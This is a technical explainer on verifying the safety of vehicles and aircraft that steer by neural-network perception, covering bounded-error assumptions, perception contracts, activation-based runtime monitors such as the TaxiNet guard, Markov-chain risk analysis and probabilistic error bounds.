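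The weak point is *S*, which the researchers estimate by sampling many states around each training state and taking the steepest slope they find. They then add a margin that depends on the spacing of the samples and on another smoothness constant that someone has to assume. The estimate could still miss a painted strip that makes the error jump from 0 to 2 m if the strip fell between two samples and nobody knew to choose the constant accordingly.

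More test data does not easily fix this. Dean and colleagues point out that the proof needs a worst-case bound, while most statistical results concern averages. The standard method of resampling the data does not even give a consistent estimate of a maximum. A new controller also takes the vehicle to places it rarely visited under the old controller, when the data was collected. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) proves a uniform error bound for another regression method, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten values per dimension, a grid over sideways offset and heading has 100 points, while a grid over the six dimensions of position and orientation in space has a million.

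At least one method derives an error bound from first principles. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) model how a camera sees a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, and use that model to train a network with a certified error bound. The object has to be fully visible, the image may differ from the model's by only a limited number of pixels, and any two camera positions that produce the same image have to be close together. Where the object's symmetry violates this last condition, the researchers exclude the affected orientations. They note that controllers built on barrier functions assume a bounded perception error instead of deriving the bound.

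Papers usually state the assumption openly. *VISION-SLS* (2026), a recent method for vision-based control, offers hard safety guarantees "given a valid overbound" on the perception error. If the error on a vehicle exceeds that bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the single number ε with a set of permitted estimates for each true state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map *M* from states to sets of estimates that meets two conditions:

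- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle meets its safety requirement if the controller receives any estimate from *M*(*x*) at each step.

In the road example, *M*(*x*) could be the interval from *x* − 0.5 to *x* + 0.5. The three-step proof above establishes correctness, and conformance is the same as the bounded-error assumption.

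Engineers can construct the sets by starting from either the perception network or the controller. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, start mostly from the controller. For a simulated electric vehicle that must stay within 2 m of the lane's centre, they centre each set on the network's typical output and make it as large as the safety requirement permits. Correctness then holds by construction, and they check it again on the controller's code. They measure how often the network's output falls inside the set, without trying to prove that it always does. The share is more than 90% under some conditions and much lower in parts of the state space. They warn against reading it as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the test images may not follow the distribution of real driving.

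Li and colleagues sampled 40,000 combinations of state and lighting for an aircraft that lands by camera, and fitted the sets to contain at least 90% of the network's estimates. The fitted sets contained 92.4%. The researchers then removed lighting conditions until they could prove that any aircraft obeying the contract lands safely. However, the theorem requires every estimate to conform, so its premise was false on 7.6% of the samples. For a racing drone with a more sensitive perception system, it was false on 27.6%.

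In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) synthesise contracts automatically and report that the contracts generalise well to images collected while the systems run. This too is evidence about how often the network conforms to them, and a proof about every step can't use such evidence directly.

### Eight accepted frames

The vehicle from the earlier road example starts on the centre line, and the network places it 2 m too far to the left in every frame, so *e* = −2. The disturbance pushes steadily to the right with *w* = 0.1, which the proof allows. The monitor accepts every estimate because the activation patterns are all familiar. Each step then follows *x*_next = 0.8*x* + 0.4 + 0.1.

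| Step | True position (m) | Estimated position (m) | Truly beyond 2 m? | Estimate beyond 2 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −2.00 | no | no |
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.50 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | −1.10 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.22 | −0.78 | no | no |
| 4 | 1.48 | −0.52 | no | no |
| 5 | 1.68 | −0.32 | no | no |
| 6 | 1.84 | −0.16 | no | no |
| 7 | 1.98 | −0.02 | no | no |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.08 | **yes** | no |

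The vehicle leaves the supposedly invariant set at step 3 and passes the safe limit at step 8, which is 0.8 seconds at ten images per second. At step 8, the estimate puts the vehicle about 0.1 m from the centre. The estimates alone would suggest that the controller had worked correctly, returning the vehicle from the far left to the middle of the road.

A check that raises an alarm when the estimate goes beyond 2 m never trips. A stricter check could use the proof's own bounds. If the vehicle is within 1 m of the centre and the error is at most 0.5 m, the estimate can't be more than 1.5 m from the centre, so this check would flag the estimate of −2 m at step 0. But if the error begins when the vehicle is 0.5 m to the right, which is well inside the invariant set, the sequence starts at the row for step 1. The estimate then never goes beyond 1.5 m, and the vehicle passes the limit seven frames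 later.

Comparing each estimate with the last one and with the steering command does not help either once the error has set in. Adding a constant error to the equation of motion gives

*x̂*_next = *x*_next + *e* = *x* − 0.2*x̂* + *w* + *e* = 0.8*x̂* + *w*

The error has dropped out. The estimates move exactly as they would if the network were perfect.

### The missing premise

An engineer who relies on both the proof and the monitor is making an argument like this:

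1. If every estimate is within ε of the true position, the vehicle stays in the safe set.
2. The monitor has accepted every estimate, so each activation pattern counts as one seen before.
3. If the pattern counts as one seen before, the estimate is within ε of the true position.
4. Therefore the vehicle stays in the safe set.

The first premise is a theorem, and the vehicle checks the second while it drives. The third premise connects the first two, but neither the theorem nor the monitor establishes it.

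The bridge may well hold for the recorded images, since the builders usually keep only those the network got right. It fails when another image, taken from a different position, produces an accepted pattern. Measured data contain many such cases. The guard on Boeing's taxiing network accepted estimates that were off by at least 3.2 m, and the monitors in the previous section also accepted many errors.

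A proof about the network's later layers, like the one that rules out steering angles above 30 degrees, could show that *x̂* stays between −2 m and 2 m, which is true in every row of the table. But the theorem requires a limit on the difference between *x̂* and *x*, which such a proof does not provide.

Raising ε until it covers every accepted error on record would make the bridge fit the recorded data, though not necessarily the next image. But with an ε of 3.2 m, the smallest invariant set in the road example would extend 3.7 m on either side, far outside the limit, so the safety proof would fail.

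The theorem remains valid when its assumption is false, but it no longer guarantees its conclusion. In practice, nothing on the vehicle reports that the assumption has failed, because the proof was finished before the vehicle set off, the monitor checks only whether activation patterns are familiar, and the estimates look normal.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They tested three controllers on three road shapes in six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real perception networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies and crashed or left its lane in the other 45.

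They then added a correction that uses a perception contract backwards. It computes the set of true states that could have produced the network's estimate, picks the riskiest one, and has the controller act on that state. They prove that the car stays safe if the network conforms to the contract. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%. The car still failed in the other 12, and the logs of all 12 showed moments when the true state lay outside the computed set, so the theorem's premise was false. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

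Given the theorem, a conformance failure must have caused the 12 unsafe runs, unless another of the theorem's assumptions failed. Miao and colleagues don't report how often conformance failed in the 33 safe runs, but it probably did in some, since conformance was 91.2% on held-out data.

In the road example, the correction can even make matters worse. At step 7 the estimate is −0.02 m, so with an assumed error of at most 0.5 m, the true position should lie between −0.52 and 0.48 m. The riskiest position in that range is the leftmost, so the controller steers right, even though the vehicle is actually 1.98 m to the right already.

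Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that an anomaly detector's output often has no direct connection to the verified guarantee. If a detector flags an image of a stop sign as out-of-distribution, for example, it is unclear how far that invalidates a proof that the car won't collide. They propose listing the proof's assumptions, building a monitor to estimate the probability that each one holds, and combining the results into a single confidence in the guarantee. These monitors address the assumptions the proof depends on, but the one for perception error would still have to judge from the vehicle's own observations whether the error is within ε, and those observations are least informative when the error is confident and familiar.

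### Isolated and persistent errors

A false premise does not make an accident certain, and there are good reasons to think that most accepted errors do no harm.

The vehicle's inertia absorbs many of these errors. From the edge of the invariant set, at 1 m, a single frame with an error of −2 m takes the vehicle to 1.30 m at worst, and it drifts back towards 1 m if the following errors are within 0.5 m again. A second, third and fourth such frame in a row take it to 1.54, 1.73 and 1.89 m, and it can still recover. A fifth takes it to 2.01 m, which is no longer survivable.

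How the errors are spaced therefore matters more than how many there are. If every second frame has an error of −2 m, the vehicle's position never exceeds about 1.83 m, however long it drives. If two out of every three frames have that error, the position eventually passes 2 m. So an accepted error rate of 50% can be safe on this road, while a much lower rate is unsafe if the errors come in one burst.

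A filter that combines successive estimates can improve on this. Suppose it detects a suspicious jump, ignores the camera and calculates the position from the last good estimate and the steering commands. The error in this position starts at no more than 0.5 m, and the disturbance adds at most 0.1 m per frame. The error therefore takes at least ten frames to reach the 1.5 m that the controller can tolerate, twice as long as the vehicle could stay safe by inertia alone.

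The filter works if the error starts abruptly and ends soon. It has to accept discrepancies of up to 1.1 m between frames, because an error within the bound may swing from +0.5 to −0.5 m and the disturbance may add 0.1 m. It can therefore detect a jump of 2 m, but not an error that grows by 1 m per frame, and once that error is constant, it no longer causes a discrepancy. After ten frames without the camera, the filter also has to start relying on some measurement again.

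Margins protect against errors of limited size, however long they last. The invariant set ends 1 m before the safe limit, so the vehicle can withstand an error that exceeds the assumed 0.5 m, as long as it stays below 1.5 m. A constant error of −1 m, for instance, never takes the vehicle beyond 1.5 m. But a wider margin needs a wider road or a more cautious controller, and Waite and colleagues warn that error bounds can make the resulting guarantee drastically conservative. Margins are also of little use against the silent errors that a lookalike marking causes, because the size of such an error depends on where the marking is, not on how accurate the network usually is.

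The third reply is that many errors are harmless. In the road example, the next position stays within 2 m of the centre line as long as |0.8*x* − 0.2*e*| ≤ 1.9. When the vehicle is on the centre line, the network can safely be off by up to 9.5 m for one frame. When it is 2 m to the right, an error to the left may not exceed 1.5 m, while an error to the right just makes the controller steer back harder.

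The landing study supports this reply. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings under the conditions they had certified, and all 30 met the safety requirement, even though some of the network's estimates violated the contract. One landing did leave the region that the proof had computed, which they attribute to the violations. All 20 test flights of the racing drone were also safe. Outside the certified conditions, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 drone flights violated the requirement, so the contracts are clearly informative about safety. But the number of runs is small. If one landing in twenty failed on average, a set of 30 landings would still have no failures about a fifth of the time.

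Judging errors one frame at a time can also be misleading. An error of −2 m keeps the vehicle within the limit for one more step whenever *x* is at most 1.875 m, which is the case at steps 0 to 6 in the table. A contract that permits every estimate that is harmless for the next step would therefore permit the first seven wrong estimates, and only the eighth, at step 7, would violate it. A tester would record a conformance rate of 7 in 8, or 87.5%, for a drive that ends outside the safe limit. Percentages like the 92.4% and 91.2% above are compatible with both very safe driving and a drive that ends this way.

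Whether silent errors are isolated depends on their cause. Random camera noise changes with every image, so the errors it produces tend to cancel out. If one frame in ten had an accepted error of −2 m, independently of the others, five such errors in a row would occur about once in three hours at ten images per second. But a painted strip at the side of a runway, a low sun or a worn lane marking stays in view across images. The network receives nearly the same picture each time, makes nearly the same mistake and produces nearly the same activation pattern, so a monitor that accepted the first frame will usually accept the next four.

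## An aircraft taxiing system with an activation-rule guard

When a closed-loop analysis uses measured error frequencies instead of an assumed error bound, it gives the probability that the vehicle leaves its safe set, not a proof that it never will. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated this probability for an aircraft steered by TaxiNet, with and without their activation-based guard. The guard let through about three quarters of the distance errors, yet the probability fell by a third or more. Much of that reduction depends on treating successive camera images as independent.

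### Bands, commands and limits

The analysis sorts distance and heading into bands, so that the aircraft has only 15 possible states:

- **Distance:** far left (8 to 4.8 m from the line), left (4.8 to 1.6 m), centre (within 1.6 m), right and far right.
- **Heading:** left, straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the taxiway's direction) and right.

The two safety properties are that the aircraft never gets more than 8 metres from the line and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it. Beyond 35 degrees, the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre.

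The same group published a complete small model of the system in a companion paper, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. This model has three distance bands instead of five, and the centre band extends 2.7 metres on either side of the line. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. A turn shifts the heading by one band, and if the new heading is not straight, the aircraft also moves one distance band to that side. The model reaches an unsafe state only if at least one estimate is wrong.

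### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix counts how often the network assigns images from each true band to each band. Of 7,035 images of an aircraft heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing these counts by the total gives the first row of this table, and the other rows come from the companion paper's code.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
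|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network is biased toward predicting left headings. It rarely misses a left heading, but it also predicts left for 30% of the images where the aircraft is heading straight.

These percentages replace the camera and the network in the analysis. At each step, the model draws a distance estimate and a heading estimate at random from the rows for the aircraft's true state, and the controller turns them into a command. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one:

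P(*s* → *s*′) = the total probability, in state *s*, of all estimates whose command moves the aircraft from *s* to *s*′

In the three-band model, when the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, the network places it in the centre band 96.2% of the time. Combining this with the heading row gives a 66% chance of a command to go straight, 29% for a right turn and 5% for a left turn. Almost all the right turns occur because the network classifies the straight heading as left.

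A wrong right turn takes the aircraft to the right-hand band with a right heading. From there, only a left turn is safe, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and another right turn would break the heading limit. The network's estimates lead to a left turn 74% of the time. The chance of becoming unsafe by this route within two steps is therefore 0.294 × 0.257, or 7.6%, and a wrong left turn at the start adds 0.1%.

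PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, does the same calculation for every possible path and adds up the probabilities of those that reach an unsafe state. It doesn't simulate runs, so the answer is exact for the model, but this doesn't show how well the model matches an aircraft.

### Rules that predict large errors

The guard checks rules about the values of neurons inside TaxiNet. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that finds such rules:

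1. Run labelled images through the network and record the neuron values in one layer.
2. Mark each image according to the property of interest, for instance whether the distance error exceeded 1 metre.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the mark by comparing one neuron at a time with a threshold.
4. Keep each path through the tree that ends in a group of images with the same mark.

Each path is a rule, such as "neuron 12 is at most 0.3 and neuron 40 is above 1.7". The guard rejects a new image if it satisfies a rule associated with large errors. Unlike a familiarity monitor, the guard can therefore reject a familiar pattern that often came with a wrong estimate, but it isn't designed to reject an unfamiliar pattern that matches none of its rules.

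Error rules can lose much of their accuracy on new images. In a network for handwritten digits, one of Gopinath and colleagues' rules matched half of the misread training images and none of the correctly read ones. On new images it caught 30% of the errors, and 80% of its alarms were for actual errors. A rule for a large vision-language model that sorted cars from trucks caught 44% of the errors in training but only 8% on new images, where 36% of its alarms were for actual errors. In that experiment, the tool had only 97 misclassified images to learn from and more than 263,000 neuron values to choose from. These figures are for single rules, and a full set would catch more errors.

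### What the TaxiNet guard lets through

The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images. The share of outputs in the correct distance band was 62.39% for all images and 65.78% for the accepted ones. For heading, the share was 69.99% for all images and 76% for the accepted ones. These percentages imply about 4,180 wrong distance outputs, of which the guard accepted about 3,120.

| | Distance | Heading |
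|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | about 4,180 | about 3,330 |
| Wrong outputs that the guard accepts | about 3,120 | about 2,190 |
| Error recall | 25% | 34% |
| False alarm rate | 13% | 11% |
| Accepted error rate | 34% | 24% |

So the guard accepts three quarters of the distance errors and two thirds of the heading errors. It rejects 18% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 18% of the errors. The guard does better than that, but only modestly for distance. The comparison slightly understates its performance, because an image with a large heading error and a correct distance counts as a false alarm in the distance column.

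The preprint's counts for the guarded distances don't quite add up. One entry, 2,984, fits its row total only if it is read as 2,894. With that correction, the rows sum to 9,094 images instead of 9,125. The missing 31 images could change the share of distance errors that pass the guard, but by less than one percentage point.

### The closed-loop result

In the guarded model, the system takes a new reading whenever the guard rejects one, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the probability of breaking each safety property against *N*, the length of the run. Their printed model code gives these approximate values:

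| | *N* | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaving the taxiway | 30 | 21% | 14% |
| Exceeding the heading limit | 4 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Exceeding the heading limit | 30 | 25% | 13% |

In the model, the guard catches only a quarter to a third of the errors but roughly halves three of the four risks. Error recall alone would not show this improvement. One reason for it is that an unsafe run usually takes several errors. The guard reduces the share of wrong headings from 30% to 24%, which makes a single error a fifth less likely but three in a row about half as likely (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

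That arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. If one cause, such as poor light, produces all three, the guard may reject all three images or accept all three, and the benefit no longer multiplies. The remaining risk is also very high for an aircraft, although the model is too crude to give an accident rate.

### Ten readings of the same scene

The independence assumption has its largest effect on repeated readings. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, and the model gives each new reading that same probability of rejection, regardless of earlier results. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million, so the guard appears to cause almost no aborted runs.

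But successive images tend to produce similar neuron values, so the same rule will often match again. If the reading after a rejection is also rejected with probability *q*, the chance of an abort at each step is 0.179 × *q*⁹.

| *q* | Abort at a given step | Abort within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 17.9% (independent) | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 90% | 7% | 88% |
| 100% | 18% | over 99% |

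The last column still treats different steps as independent. The true *q* for TaxiNet is unknown, and measuring it would require images in the order the camera took them. A value near 90% seems plausible for pictures taken a fraction of a second apart. At that value, the one-in-a-million nuisance would become the normal outcome.

The similarity of successive images affects safety as well as availability. In the model, a new reading after a rejection is a chance to get a better estimate. In practice, a small flicker might be enough for the guard to accept the next image while the network makes almost the same mistake. If the guard rejects all ten images, the abort may well prevent an accident, provided that the aircraft can stop safely where it is. The guard could therefore still make the aircraft safer, but it would interrupt taxiing much more often than the model predicts.

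Research on cars supports the concern about sequences. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how the car's perception failed. The car avoided more collisions as it detected the vehicle in more of the images, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, therefore defines hazards by sequences of errors. For instance, several wrong positions in a row can give a wrong speed for an oncoming car and lead to a dangerous left turn. The formula that links single-frame errors to such a sequence has to change with the conditions, because rain or snow can cause a run of errors.

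The guarded model also uses one pass rate for every state of the aircraft. This seems reasonable for distance, at least at the edges of the taxiway, since the guard rejected 183 of 1,027 images (17.8%) in the two outermost bands, almost exactly the overall rejection rate. The rate could still vary with heading or lighting.

### Bright and dark images

Light turns out to matter a great deal. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into a bright set and a dark set. Heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the matrix entries they print show where the left-leaning errors come from:

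| Light | Reads centre, straight | Reads centre, left | Other printed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 964 | 44 | 48 |
| Dark | 499 | 621 | 27 |

In the dark, the network classifies this aircraft as heading left more often than it classifies the heading correctly. Among the printed entries, this error occurs in 54% of the dark images and 4% of the bright ones. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 29%, close to the 30.4% in the pooled heading row. A model that applied this average to every image would give a 0.2% chance of five such errors in five images. But if the light stays the same for all five, the chance is 4.6% in the dark and practically zero in bright light. The average of those two chances is 2.3%, about eleven times the model's estimate.

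Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and ran it without a guard for two periods of 20 steps. The table gives the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre band with a straight heading.

| Light in the two periods | Probability of an unsafe state |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
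| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled model chooses bright or dark conditions at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images. If the separate models are right, it overstates the risk in steady bright light tenfold and gives little more than half the true figure for steady darkness. The 2023 results for the guard rely on the same kind of pooling, so they describe an average over the images Boeing happened to supply. An airport where aircraft taxi mostly at dusk would need different numbers. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute probabilities because the models are so simplified, but a difference between 3% and 55% is hard to explain by simplification alone.

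### What happens inside a band

A Markov chain of this kind also gives the network one error rate for a whole band of distances from the line. An aircraft 1.7 metres from the line and one 4.7 metres from it are in the same state, although TaxiNet may perform very differently at those two distances.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection against the TaxiNet study. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that the study calculated confidence intervals for the error rates, but those intervals are for the average over a band. To test how much this matters, they simulated a car that has to brake for a parked vehicle when an object detector recognises it. In 500 runs starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times.

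They then tried to predict the probability of a safe stop from separately collected images. A model with a single measured detection rate per band gave a range that missed the true probability at every band width they tried. Adding confidence intervals, which is closer to what the TaxiNet study did, worked only for narrow bands. Widening the intervals to allow for changes in performance within each band made the range cover the true probability at every width, but the ranges were quite broad when the bands were wide.

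Band width changes the TaxiNet results too. The three-band model gives a probability of about 15% that the aircraft becomes unsafe within three steps, while the two unguarded risks in the five-band model add up to less than 3% at *N* = 4. Each turn moves the aircraft by a whole band, however wide the bands are, so in the three-band model one wrong turn takes it from the centre to the outermost band.

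### Assuming the worst about the estimates

The companion paper uses no error rates and assumes the network can return any estimate at any time. Its analysis works backwards from the unsafe states to find and forbid the estimates that would lead to them. The result is the weakest assumption, the most permissive rule about sequences of estimates that still guarantees safety. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the system before a forbidden estimate takes effect.

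For the three-band model, this monitor has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. It infers where the aircraft must be without access to the true position. This is possible because the aircraft is known to start in the centre, heading straight, and each estimate determines a command, which determines a movement. After a right turn from the centre, for example, the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left.

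Such a monitor lets many wrong estimates through. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, the network gets at least one of the two bands wrong 69% of the time, but only 26% of its estimates lead to an unsafe command. The monitor blocks exactly that 26%, whether or not their activation patterns look familiar. PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never violates either safety property.

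The drawback is that the monitor often stops the aircraft. At the reported error rates, it would do so within four steps about 22% of the time, and the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the run gets longer. A more accurate network only slows this increase. The guarantee also holds only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. If a gust of wind or a slippery patch shifts the aircraft into another band, the monitor keeps tracking the wrong position because it has no independent measurement of where the aircraft is.

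## Replacing the fixed error bound with a probability

Engineers who admit that a monitor will sometimes accept an error larger than ε can replace the bounded-error assumption with a weaker premise:

P(|*e*| > ε | the monitor accepts) ≤ δ

The vertical bar means "given that", so the premise is that an accepted estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most δ. If an output counts as wrong when its error exceeds ε, δ is an upper limit on the accepted error rate. The conclusion also becomes weaker, because the vehicle may now leave the safe set with a limited probability. That probability depends on δ, the length of the drive, and whether errors come singly or in bursts.

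### Calculating the accepted error rate

Let *p* be the network's error rate, *r* the monitor's error recall and *f* its false alarm rate. The monitor accepts a share 1 − *r* of the wrong outputs and a share 1 − *f* of the right ones. Bayes' rule then gives

accepted error rate = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of its outputs, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are wrong, and the monitor accepts 200 of them. It also accepts 94,050 of the 99,000 correct outputs. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore 200/94,250, or 0.21%.

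The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The monitor multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.21 in this example. A monitor that rejects outputs at random has *r* = *f*, so the factor is 1. False alarms therefore trigger the fallback and also make the accepted outputs less reliable. With a false alarm rate of 50% and the same recall, the accepted error rate would be 0.40%.

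To reach δ = 0.0001 with the same network and 5% false alarms, the monitor would need to catch about 99.1% of errors. The box monitor in the runway study caught about 20%. The alternative is a better network, but with a monitor that catches 80% of errors, the network could be wrong no more than about once in 2,100 outputs.

All three rates also change with the conditions. If rain raised the network's error rate from 1% to 5%, the accepted error rate would rise from 0.21% to 1.1%, even if the monitor worked as well as before.

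### From one frame to a whole drive

The bounded-error proof still applies to any drive in which every accepted error stays within ε. By the union bound, the chance that a drive of *T* frames contains a larger accepted error is at most *T*δ. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent.

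At ten frames a second and δ = 0.0001, a ten-second manoeuvre has 100 frames, so the chance of at least one bad frame is at most 1%. An hour has 36,000 frames, and 3.6 of them will be bad on average. The union bound is then greater than 1 and gives no information. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad frame in an hour is 97%. Reducing it to 1% would take a δ of about 0.0000003.

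A proof that allows for short runs of bad frames can use a larger δ. The vehicle in the earlier road example can survive four consecutive frames with an error of 2 m, but not always a fifth. Let *q* be the probability that the frame after a bad one is also bad. The probability that five given consecutive frames are all bad is then δ*q*⁴. The table shows how this probability changes with *q* when δ is 0.0001.

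| *q* | Chance that five given frames are all bad | Bursts per hour | Average wait for a burst of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 3.6 | 3 × 10¹⁵ hours |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 | 9 hours |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 4 hours |
| 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.036 | 29 hours |

With the same δ, the average wait for a dangerous burst is more than twenty times the age of the universe if errors are independent, but a few hours if they tend to persist. The wait is longer again at *q* = 0.99 because the same number of bad frames falls into fewer, longer bursts.

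So δ is of little use for estimating the risk unless *q* is also known. Like the TaxiNet guard's chance of repeated rejections, *q* can only be measured on images in the order the camera took them.

### How much testing a small δ requires

Suppose a test of *n* independent accepted outputs finds no error above ε. If the true rate of such errors is δ, the chance of this result is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*n*δ) when δ is small. This chance is about 5% at δ = 3/*n* and lower at any higher rate, so the test bounds δ by about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

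Showing that δ is at most 0.0001 therefore takes 30,000 independent outputs without a failure. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need 47,000 outputs. Showing that δ is low enough for a 1% chance of a bad frame per hour would take 10.8 million outputs without a failure.

Bounds must be looser when many rates are bounded at once with the same overall confidence. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate how often a network reports each possible state when the aircraft is in a given state. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for any sample size and have both a lower and an upper limit. For an outcome that never occurred, the upper limit of a 95% interval is about 3.7/*n*. Their taxiing model has 16 states and 16 possible readings, which gives 256 rates. For 95% confidence that all 256 intervals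 are correct, with the remaining 5% divided equally among them, that limit rises to about 9.2/*n*.

A camera running at ten frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but frames from the same scene are not independent samples. Suppose the recording shows 100 different scenes, and the network is either right or wrong throughout each one. The test then has 100 samples. If it finds no errors, it bounds the share of scenes the network gets wrong at 3%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent samples would give. Doubling the frame rate would not lower this bound, because the number of scenes would stay the same.

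One solution is to count whole drives. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) treats each simulated run as one sample because the errors within a run may depend on one another. By the rule of three, 300 independent drives without a failure bound the failure rate at 1% per drive. This bound doesn't apply to individual frames, but a rate per drive is more useful in a safety argument.

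### Confidence in the proof's assumptions

A δ measured in testing is an average over the test conditions, and the risk at a particular moment may be much higher. To estimate that momentary risk while the vehicle is moving, Ruchkin and colleagues calculate a combined confidence from monitors of the proof's assumptions.

In a safety argument, too much confidence is worse than too little. The researchers therefore define a conservative calibration error, which is the largest amount by which a monitor *M* overestimates the chance that an assumption *A* holds:

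CCE(*M*, *A*) = max over *p* of [*p* − P(*A* | *M* = *p*)]

For example, if the assumption holds in only 70% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9, the error is at least 0.2. An error of zero or less means the monitor never overestimates.

Suppose this error is at most *e* for the combined assumptions. It is then also at most *e* for safety itself:

1. The proof shows that the vehicle is safe whenever the assumptions hold.
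2. When the monitor outputs *p*, the assumptions hold with probability at least *p* − *e*.
3. So when the monitor outputs *p*, the vehicle is safe with probability at least *p* − *e*.

Two further conditions must hold to limit underestimates as well. The model must account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and a violated assumption must usually lead to failure. Otherwise, the vehicle would often be safe when the monitor reported low confidence.

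The simplest way to combine two monitors is to multiply their outputs. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that both monitors' assumptions hold. The proof requires the two assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, and each assumption to be independent of the combined confidence given its own monitor's output. If the monitors are off by at most *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their product is *x*, both assumptions hold with probability at least (*x* − *e*₁)(*x* − *e*₂), as long as neither factor is negative. This bound is quite loose. When the product is 0.9, it guarantees only 0.81 with perfectly calibrated monitors, and 0.64 if each monitor can be off by 0.1.

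They tested the approach on two simulated vehicles with neural controllers:

- **Mountain car:** In this standard test problem, an underpowered car has to gather speed on one hill to climb another. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The hill was steeper than the proof assumed in about half of the 2,002 runs.
- **Underwater vehicle:** The vehicle inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In each of 194 runs, there was a 33% chance that a fin would get stuck.

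In both cases, one monitor estimated whether the vehicle's state was in the range the proof covered (for the car, its starting position and the sensor noise), and another checked whether recent measurements fitted the assumed motion. The table shows how well each monitor and each combination predicted safety. AUROC here measures how well they ranked safe cases above unsafe ones.

| | Car: AUROC | Car: largest overestimate | Underwater: AUROC | Underwater: largest overestimate |
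|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped. Logistic regression mostly gave smaller overestimates of safety than multiplying the monitors' outputs, but it needs data in which both monitors ran together. Engineers who use the product can develop and calibrate the monitors separately. The researchers also recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, the product then no longer overestimated safety, but its average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overestimate hardly changed.

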